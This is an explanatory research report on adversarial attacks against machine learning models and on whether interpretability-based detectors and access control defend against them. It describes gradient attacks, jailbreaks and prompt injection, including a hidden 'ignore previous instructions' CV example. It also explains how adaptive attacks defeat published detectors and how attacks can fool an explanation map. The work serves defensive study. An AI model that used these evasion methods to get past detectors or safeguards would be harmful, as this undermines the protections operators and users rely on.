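# Can model interpretability and access control reduce the risk of adversarial attacks on machine learning systems?

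## What is an adversarial attack, and what does an attacker need to know?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. An adversarial attack tries to make a trained model err, or break its rules, through a specially built input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes among the early cases the spam filters that researchers learned to fool with altered messages in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks, the layered models that now underlie image recognition and chatbots. Later attacks used physical objects, such as printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and black and white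 stickers that misled a road sign classifier.

Interpretability methods, which are used to find out how a model computes its outputs, could help a defender recognise or withstand a hostile input. Access control consists of rules on who may use a model, how often, what it returns, and what the model itself may access. These rules could deny an attacker the information needed to build a hostile input. How much either defence can achieve depends on what an attack consists of and what the attacker needs to know.

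### Adversarial examples

The attack that researchers understand best is the adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Write x for the original input (a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel), y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change d that solves this problem:

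maximise L(x + d, y), with every coordinate of d at most e in size.

The limit e is meant to keep the change too small to matter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies it by the precision of the data. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore smaller changes.

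It is not obvious why such a change should ever have an effect. Their explanation starts from the simplest model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker who wants to lower the score moves every input by e in the direction that hurts: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. Each move contributes e times the size of that weight, so the score shifts by

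e × (sum of the absolute weights).

If a model has 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, and e = 0.05, the absolute weights add up to 100 and the attack shifts the score by 5. Suppose the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)). It then assigns an input with a score of +2 to the positive class with 88% confidence. An attack that changes each input value by at most 0.05 lowers the score to −3 and the confidence to 5%.

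Random noise of the same size does far less. If each input moves up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.16. An attack does more damage because its thousand small changes all push the score the same way. The damage grows with the number of inputs, which is why images are such easy targets. The attacker doesn't need to use the full 0.05. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that a linear classifier's score can be exactly reversed by moving each input by twice the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here, that means moving each input by 0.04, which changes the score from +2 to −2.

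Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With e = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits. A deep network behaves roughly linearly over short distances, so the attacker can replace the weights with the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each input rises. The attacker then moves each input by e in the direction of the gradient's sign. One such step, no larger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed the label that GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, gave to a photograph. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times.

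Linearity may not be the only cause. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible cause, that image models rely on features of the data that do not match human perception. This second explanation offers more scope for interpretability. Neither explanation has led to a solution. In *Position*, a 2025 paper on the state of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues judged that even robustness to small, bounded changes remained largely unsolved.

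### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The counterparts for language models include jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making explosives. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in text the model reads, such as a web page or email, to divert it from its user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user.

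In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV, and the model may comply. Database software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as a single run of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

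These attacks have no equivalent of the limit e. The limit made sense for images because the right label depends on the picture, so someone who replaces a cat with a dog and gets the label "dog" hasn't fooled the model. Instructions for explosives are harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so the attacker can rewrite the prompt completely, wrap it in a story or spread it over a long conversation. Success is also harder to measure. An evaluator can check a misclassification by comparing two labels, but harm depends on what a text means and, as Rando and colleagues stress, has no formal definition. Researchers at first searched replies for set phrases. Now they mostly use a second language model to judge the replies, but that model also makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack.

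Rando and colleagues argue that it is difficult even to define what a chatbot must never produce, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are responding to the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, since a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier has to keep identifying objects correctly.

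Searching for attacks also works differently with text, which changes by whole words rather than in tiny steps, so gradients are a poor guide. A short program finds better attacks on image classifiers than any person could, but Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that expert humans still routinely beat automated methods at attacking language models.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much of the target they can observe, and each level of access permits a different kind of attack.

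| Access | What the attacker has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's parameters, and with them the gradients | The attacker calculates a damaging change directly. |
| Black-box with scores | Queries that return a confidence for each possible output | The attacker nudges the input, watches the scores move and estimates the gradient from the differences. |
| Decision-only | Queries that return only the final label, or only whether the system blocked the query | The attacker finds a point where the answer flips and works along that boundary towards the original input. |
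| No queries | No contact with the target | The attacker develops the attack on a surrogate model, one under the attacker's own control, and then uses it on the target (a transfer attack). |

In the linear model, an attacker with white-box access can read off the signs of the thousand weights. An attacker who sees only scores can raise one input at a time and note whether the score goes up, which takes about a thousand queries. An attacker who sees only decisions learns nothing from such a small change while the score is near +2, because the label stays the same, and must first find an input whose score is close to zero. An attacker who can't query the model must take the signs from a surrogate. If 80% of them are right, the score shifts by 3 instead of 5, which is still enough to move it from +2 to −1.

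These categories are somewhat rough. Security researchers also use the term gray-box access, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. For a language model, the scores are the probabilities of possible next tokens. An attacker who can't see them still sees the generated text, which can reveal much more than a bare label. According to NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), more detailed output can make a successful attack more likely, and attacks that use only the model's prediction are possible but technically harder.

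Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who defeat deployed systems mostly use simple tactics, including guesswork. Vassilev and colleagues summarise one case from the paper, which involved a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of running an optimisation. A defence that only hinders gradient calculations would have done little against these attacks.

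### Why a test needs an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. Tests that leave out adaptive attacks tend to overestimate the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that prompts from a fixed collection stay the same whatever the defence does, whereas a live attacker can study each reply and change the next prompt to find the defence's weak spots. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses both kinds of attacker to test agents, which are models that browse the web on a user's behalf. The non-adaptive attacker uses one fixed pop-up and landing page for each attack, while the adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and refine the attack against that defence.

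Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones against the same defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, meaning that almost no attempted attacks, or almost no targeted requests, succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. A standard set of fixed attacks got past it as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search did so more than 95% of the time. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar history for image classifiers, in which one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another team later circumvented 13 defences.

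Researchers disagree about how much effort a tester should allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed large computing resources to find out whether an attacker can break a defence at all, and they did not consider a defence secure if a day's work on rented hardware could break it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue from economics that anyone with enough resources will succeed, and that the purpose of security is to increase the resources an attack requires. The choice of standard matters a great deal for access control, which works largely by increasing those resources. A cap on queries fails by definition if the test assumes unlimited queries, but it may still stop most of the people who would try an attack.

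### What each defence changes

Interpretability lets a defender look beyond a model's input and output, by examining the activations (the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input) or estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the result. Access control limits what the attacker can see. A provider that withholds scores, caps queries or closes accounts pushes the attacker towards the bottom of the table, but the model is as fragile as before. The linear classifier, for example, still shifts by 5 for anyone who learns the signs of its weights. Limiting what the model itself may reach reduces the damage after an attack has succeeded. David C recommends, for instance, that a model processing emails from strangers should have no access to privileged tools.

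Detecting an attack is different from resisting it. A system detects an attack when it flags the input as hostile so that it can be blocked, and resists one when it produces the right output anyway. Suppose a second linear model reaches the same score of +2 from only 30 inputs, again with weights of size 0.1. Its absolute weights add up to 3, so the worst possible change at e = 0.05 moves the score by 0.15 and the classification stays the same. But the model loses whatever information the other 970 inputs held, which is an example of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that Vassilev and colleagues describe as inherent.

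Detectors can fail by missing attacks or by raising false alarms. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) documents both failures in existing jailbreak detectors. Adaptive attacks reduced the share of attacks caught to near zero, and prompts that only looked malicious raised the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged. Even a low false positive rate matters at scale, because a detector with a rate of 1% flags 10,000 of every million harmless prompts. If it also catches 100 real attacks in the same traffic, about 99% of its alarms are false.

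For image classifiers, detecting an attack is as difficult as building a defence against it, according to work cited by Vassilev and colleagues. Detection is also of limited use to a driverless car, which still has to determine the speed limit after recognising a doctored sign. It is more useful to a chatbot, because refusing is the correct response to a jailbreak, so a good enough detector would be a sufficient defence. With prompt injection, blocking the hostile email or web page protects the user but may leave the task undone.

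## Can an explanation of a model's decision reveal that the input is adversarial?

Interpretability suggests a way to tell adversarial examples from harmless inputs. People recognise a face by its eyes, nose and mouth, and an adversarial change leaves these looking the same. If the change still alters a network's answer, the network must have relied on something else. A defender who could identify the features behind a decision could therefore distrust any decision based on features no human would use.

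*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents AmI, a detector of adversarial inputs for face recognition that is based on this idea. In one example, a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher was altered too slightly for a person to see, and VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network, identified her as the actor A.J. Buckley. To test an answer like this, AmI strengthens the parts of the network that respond to facial features and checks whether the answer stays the same.

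### How AmI works

A network consists of units called neurons, each of which outputs one activation. AmI starts by finding the neurons that respond to a particular facial feature, such as the nose. The researchers paste other people's noses into a photograph and keep the neurons whose activations change by more than the median for their layer. They then paste the original nose into photographs of other people and keep the neurons whose activations change by no more than the median. Neurons that pass both tests are the "witnesses" for the nose. Ten photographs are enough to identify them, and each facial feature has fewer than 20 in any layer, although the layers contain between 64 and 4,096 neurons. The witnesses seem to carry the right information, because a small classifier using only the nose witnesses detected whether a picture contained a nose with about 98% accuracy.

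AmI then makes a copy of the network in which the witnesses are stronger and other neurons weaker. A witness with activation v gets the new value

v' = 1.15v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (b × s))) × v,

where min is the smallest activation, s is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer, and b is a setting that Tao and colleagues fixed at 60. If a witness lies two standard deviations above the minimum, the term in the outer brackets is 0.03 and the activation rises by 18%. Other neurons shrink if their activations exceed the witnesses' mean, by 2% at two standard deviations above it. AmI also crops and stretches some of the weaker neurons' activation grids to disturb fine detail.

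Finally, AmI runs each photograph through both networks and flags it if they identify different people. Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack with 100 adversarial examples each. AmI caught 94% on average, with the lowest rate, 85%, for attacks that add glasses to the face. It also flagged 9.9% of harmless photographs. Feature squeezing, a method that coarsens or blurs the image and checks whether the answer changes, caught 55% and flagged 23% of harmless photographs.

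One of their side experiments casts doubt on how AmI caught attacks. When they left out the nose witnesses, AmI caught about as many attacks as before, but its false positive rate rose to 27%. This suggests that the nose witnesses kept AmI from flagging ordinary faces, and that almost any disturbance of the network was enough to change its prediction for an adversarial example. If so, an attacker only needs to make an example that withstands some disturbance, not one that imitates a real nose.

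### Carlini's attack and the reply

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%. He built his adversarial examples against the original face network alone and ignored AmI's design. For each photograph, he picked a wrong identity at random and looked for an altered version that the network assigned to that identity with high confidence. He repeated this until AmI's second network made the same mistake. The attack eventually succeeded on every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts. He limited the change to each pixel to 0.01, a third of the usual size.

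The 94% and the 0% are less contradictory than they look, because Tao and colleagues counted attempts, while Carlini counted attackers who can try again. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI rejected about 97% of them. Carlini's count is the one that matters for security, unless something stops attackers from retrying. Someone with a private copy of AmI can retry indefinitely, but someone who has to use the live system makes about 25 queries, which its operator could notice or cap.

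Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, partly defended the method. When they changed b from 60 to 5, AmI caught examples made with Carlini's code that it had previously missed. But they could not reproduce AmI's published detection rates with b at 60. At that setting, AmI caught only 19% of one set of patch attacks, which alter a small region of the picture, compared with the 97% reported in the original paper. To match the published rates, they had to choose b separately for different attacks: 8 for patches, 12 and 14 for two gradient attacks, and 16.5 and 19 for glasses.

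This reply does not show that AmI can resist attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose b to suit it. Ma and colleagues settled on 5 after AmI had missed the examples, and they ran no new attack against the retuned detector, although Carlini's method of trying until something passes would apply to it unchanged. They also didn't give a false positive rate for the new setting, and there was reason to expect a high one. With b at 5, a witness two standard deviations above the minimum rises by 48% instead of 18%, so the altered network differs more from the original on every photograph, including harmless ones.

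Ma and Ye (2025), two of the three authors, later supplied the missing number in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They ran AmI with b at 5 on 6,705 photographs that they had altered with Carlini's code. It flagged all 1,320 that fooled the face network, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that did not. Ma and Ye classify these 4,948 as false positives, although they also carried the attacker's changes. Because AmI flagged nearly everything at this setting, it would have caught nearly any attack. AmI had missed only three examples with b at 60 that it caught with b at 5. Its results also varied with the operating system and software framework, which is another reason Ma and Ye consider its practical use limited.

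### Detectors that use feature attribution

AmI works only where someone can name the relevant features in advance. Feature attribution is more general, because it gives every part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, calculate the score by leaving out one pixel at a time:

attribution of pixel i = p(x) − p(x with pixel i set to 0),

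where p is the probability of the class that the network predicts for x. They noticed that these attributions are more widely spread for adversarial examples than for natural images. Their basic detector measures the spread by the interquartile range (the gap between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking) and flags an image when the gap exceeds a threshold.

A wide spread of attributions may come from the image being close to the boundary between two classes, and have little to do with whether the features make sense to people. Many attacks stop soon after the label flips, which leaves the image near this boundary, where every pixel has more influence. With a logistic output, a small change in the score changes the probability p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so attributions are about 25 times as large at the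 boundary. An attacker can avoid this region by making the network confidently wrong, and Yang and colleagues found that the basic detector did poorly on such examples. They therefore added attributions for neurons in the middle layers, where some of the uncertainty remained, and trained a small classifier on the spreads.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this version caught 86% of the examples from a strong attack at a false positive rate of 1%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and with a different network, it caught 7% at the same false positive rate and 88% at a false positive rate of 10%. In both cases the classifier had trained on examples of the attack it was tested on. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, also reported high accuracy with a detector network that reads SHAP values, which divide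 the credit for an output among features by considering many combinations of them.

Explanations of a model's decisions look unusual when the input comes from an ordinary attack. But an attacker who knows that someone will examine the explanation can try to make it look normal.

### Fooling the classifier and the explanation together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack that does this. Many explanation methods produce an attribution map, a picture that highlights the parts of the image that contributed most. The attacker chooses a wrong label and a map, and looks for an altered image that minimises

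(prediction loss) + k × (distance between the image's map and the chosen map),

with the change to each pixel limited to e as before. The prediction loss is small when the classifier gives the chosen label, and k sets the balance between the two aims. To fool the defender, the attacker chooses the map of the original, unaltered image.

The attack assumes white-box access to both the classifier and the explanation method. Some maps consist of gradients, so the attacker also has to know how the gradient changes with the image. In a network made of straight-line pieces, the gradient is constant within each piece, which gives the attacker no guidance on how to alter the map. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by replacing the corners between pieces with smooth curves during the attack.

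Zhang and colleagues tested four explanation methods on two image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs for each. In every combination, at least 96% of the attacks produced the attacker's chosen label, and the explanation maps looked like those of unaltered images. The attacker could also make the map highlight a random patch, with 99% to 100% success. A skin cancer classifier was vulnerable too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacks work because each explanation method captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour, such as its gradients or the activations in a late layer, so an attacker has to keep only that aspect looking normal.

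Some of Zhang and colleagues' findings favour the defender. An example made to fool one explanation method rarely fooled another, so a defender could use several at once, although an attacker who knew this could add all of them to the loss. They also proved a limit for integrated gradients, a method whose attributions add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for an image and for a reference image. If the original photograph is the reference and the attack raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.02 to 0.98, the attributions must sum to 0.96, so their absolute values sum to at least 0.96. No attack can change the prediction this much without a matching change in the attributions. But a defender doesn't have the original photograph to compare with, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the limit may be too loose to prevent effective attacks.

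Their attack targeted maps, not the spread that Yang and colleagues measure, so it does not directly refute that detector. But it removes the main reason to trust the detector, which was that a wrong decision would produce an odd explanation.

### The ten-detector study

Earlier attacks had already fooled classifiers together with detectors that didn't use explanations. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, three of which used the network's inner layers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows its design and parameters, and one who knows only the design and trains a surrogate. Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had.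 All ten failed against the attacker who knew their design and parameters.

The attackers usually treated "adversarial" as one more class that the system could output, then searched for an image that the system would mislabel without classifying it as adversarial. One detector that used the classifier's inner layers had caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught 81% of stronger attacks, with a false positive rate of 28%, and an attacker who knew how the detector worked evaded it completely with changes that were still invisible. Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection, since 84% of the examples made against a surrogate detector also fooled the real one.

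The most resistant detector repeated the classification many times, with random neurons switched off, and checked whether the answers varied. It caught 60% of the examples from the first attack designed against it. A revised attack searched for images that fooled many of the random variants at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. It had to change images about five times as much as an attack on the CIFAR-10 network without the detector, but people still couldn't see the difference. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one that was not completely broken.

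Carlini and Wagner also explained why one detector had seemed to work. It relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images of handwritten digits. The difference came from the margins, which are nearly always blank in that collection, while attacks tended to leave faint marks there. An attacker could avoid changing the margins, and on CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared. More generally, they concluded that no known intrinsic property distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary images. A detector based on explanations would work only if the explanation supplied such a property.

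### Tests since 2025

The experiments so far date mostly from 2017 to 2019 and used networks that are small by current standards. Newer work has not overturned their main finding. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) says that adaptive attackers routinely bypass existing detectors that lack a formal guarantee, and proposes one with such a guarantee.

Few of the newer detectors produce an explanation in the sense that AmI did, but *Extending XReason* (2025) does. It uses formal explanations to protect a classifier that separates normal network traffic from intrusions. These explanations identify feature values that provably suffice for a model's decision. Of 8,853 test samples, 2,821 fooled the classifier after small changes, and the detector identified 1,731 of these (61%).

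Other methods examine a model's internal activations without requiring the features they use to be ones a human would use. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) deals with models that take both images and text. A second network breaks their activations into many separate features, and the method selects those that respond most differently to attacked and clean images. This selection requires examples of known attacks, whereas AmI's witnesses were chosen using harmless photographs and a human idea of what matters in a face. An attacker can therefore look for attacks that don't activate the selected features.

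Several recent detectors also detect attacks they were not trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on one family of attacks and reports strong results on four others. Its evaluation includes an adaptive attack, and so does the evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another.

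Detectors can perform poorly against adaptive attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, on the theory that an adversarial change disturbs some layers much more than others. When a white-box attacker targeted the classifier and the detector together, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% at a 5% false positive rate.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

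Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a reason to expect these failures beyond possible bad design. He proved that any good detector can be turned into a robust classifier, which researchers already know is very hard to build.

A detector is robust on an image x at distance e if it labels x correctly and, for every image within distance e of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The theorem is that one can use such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly labels every image within e/2 of x.

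The classifier works as follows. Given an image z, it runs the detector. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches through the images within e/2 of z until it finds one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that image. (If it finds none, it guesses.)

To prove that this works, we can consider any z within e/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within e of x. If the detector rejects z, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within e/2 of z. The search may stop at some other image w, but w is within e/2 of z, and z is within e/2 of x, so w is within e of x. Since the detector accepted w, the classifier's label for w is correct by assumption. The classifier therefore gives the correct label in both cases.

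The argument applies to each image separately, so the classifier is robust at e/2 on at least as large a share of images as the detector is at e. The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code that can detect two errors can correct one. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at e/2 can be turned into a detector robust at e. That detector rejects an image whenever it finds a differently labelled one within e/2, so it also rejects some harmless images.

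This classifier is too slow to use because of the search it requires. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to 4 brightness steps in either direction, there are up to 9 to the power of 3,072 images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr proposes the classifier as a way to test whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Researchers know of no way to make a classifier more robust by giving it more computation when it classifies an image, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power. So if a detector's reported results imply a slow classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have made an unannounced breakthrough or the results are wrong.

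He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied such a breakthrough. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks. Another of the 14 detectors used feature attribution. Its claims implied a robust accuracy of at least 30%, where existing classifiers reached 55%, so they were believable but gave no evidence that explanations give a detector an advantage.

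The theorem does not rule out useful detectors. It allows a detector to handle changes twice as large as a classifier can, and the best results with mathematical guarantees on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, with 39% robust accuracy for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255. It also allows for a fast detector on a problem where every robust classifier is slow. Finally, the theorem concerns a worst-case attacker, who finds any weak point within distance e. A detector can fall far short of stopping that attacker and still catch people who use standard attacks or get only a few attempts.

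The proof only works for distance measures in which two steps of e/2 never add up to more than e. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for patch attacks, the number of adjoining pixels changed, does not have this property. Jailbreaks have no limit e, so the theorem does not show how well a detector for language models can work.

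## Does understanding a model's internal features make it harder to fool?

A detector doesn't make the classifier itself harder to fool. To do that, a defender has to change what the classifier learns or how it stores what it learns. Which change would help depends on why adversarial examples exist. They may exploit predictive patterns that people don't notice, or they may arise because networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

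### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attackers exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker can make. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will learn any useful feature, including non-robust ones that no person would see.

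*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a classifier does best by relying on fragile features. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are mostly noise but lean slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time.

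An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 makes those features lean toward the wrong label, and their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that used only the strong feature would stay at 95% accuracy, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this example any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

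Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building a training set that looked mislabelled. For each photograph, such as one of a dog, they picked another class at random, such as "cat", and altered the photograph imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The same method reached 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The alterations must have contained something that helps to identify real cats. This would also explain why transfer attacks work, since two networks trained on similar data will tend to learn the same fragile features.

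On this account, the remedy is to stop the network from using fragile features. The standard method is adversarial training, which alters images to fool the network at every training step and trains it to label them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues also tried rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier.

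*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a 2023 reply by Li, Wang and colleagues, makes both results look weaker. They tested the same kinds of images with three training methods that don't use labels, such as predicting hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, images with only robust features gave at least 79% of normal accuracy under every method, while images with only fragile features gave as little as 31%. They conclude that fragile features are mostly shortcuts that work for one kind of training. They also found that a classifier trained on the "robust" images had only limited robustness against stronger attacks.

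Even if patterns that people can't recognise are shortcuts, ordinary classifiers use them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an explanation of such a classifier therefore can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. A faithful explanation includes these patterns, and removing them so that it looks sensible leaves out part of what determined the answer. To solve this, a defender has to train a different classifier rather than explain the existing one better.

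### Too many features for too few neurons

The other account comes from interpretability research. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store features and then reproduce them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. A layer of two neurons has room for only two such directions at right angles, but when each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, a network with two hidden neurons learned to store five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

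The price is interference. Picture the five features as arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart around a circle. The layer adds up the arrows, each multiplied by the strength of its feature (a1 to a5). To read feature 1, the network measures how far the total points along the first arrow:

reading of feature 1 = a1 + 0.31 × a2 − 0.81 × a3 − 0.81 × a4 + 0.31 × a5.

The weights are the cosines of the angles between the arrows. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the network gets a false reading of 0.31 for feature 1. It can ignore any reading below 0.5, and because features rarely occur together, this nearly always works. An attacker can make features 2 and 5 appear together, which raises the false reading for feature 1 to 0.62. The two neurons then hold exactly the values that feature 1 would produce by itself at strength 0.62, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

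Small changes also have a larger effect when features share neurons. Suppose an attacker can move each feature up or down by 0.1. If feature 1 had its own neuron, its reading would change by at most 0.1. In the pentagon, it can change by 0.1 × (1 + 0.31 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.31), or about 0.32. The largest possible change is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, as it was for the linear classifier with a thousand inputs.

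Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to guess how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons, and varied how rare the features were. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and features interfered about twice as much in the ordinary networks they compared as in the robust ones.

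Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, a real image classifier. Nobody can yet measure superposition in it directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active features, and took its errors as a sign of superposition. The errors were smaller for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attackers disturb one feature by switching on many others. However, a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128.

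The evidence from ResNet18 is indirect. Gorton and Lewis could test whether superposition fell when they made the network more robust, but they had no way to reduce superposition and see whether robustness increased. Even in the toy networks, superposition didn't fully explain robustness, since adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that it also matters which features overlap.

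In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement of features. For a toy classifier, they derived the best attack for turning one class into another, which changes each input in proportion to how far its arrow points from the old class towards the new one. Attacks found by a standard gradient search pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave the hidden layer one dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

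The arrangement also determined how often attacks transferred. Attacks built on one network fooled another only 5% of the time when the training data let the networks arrange their features in any order, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's parameters may therefore still succeed by using a surrogate trained on similar data.

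Results for real image classifiers were less clear. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the output and measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so crowding in that layer can't be the only cause of vulnerability. They therefore describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They also found that weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small, squeezed the classes into fewer effective dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, so ordinary training choices may add to the problem.

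The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the trouble lies in the data, a network of any size will learn fragile features unless its training discourages them, at some loss of accuracy. If it lies in how the network stores features, a larger network could in principle keep the same features and give each more room. Both accounts may be partly right. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't rely on fragile features, while Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network learned something from the "mislabelled" images because they contained interfering combinations of useful features. To decide between the accounts, researchers would need to change superposition in a full-sized network without changing anything else, and no one knows how to do that.

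### Robust models and readable gradients

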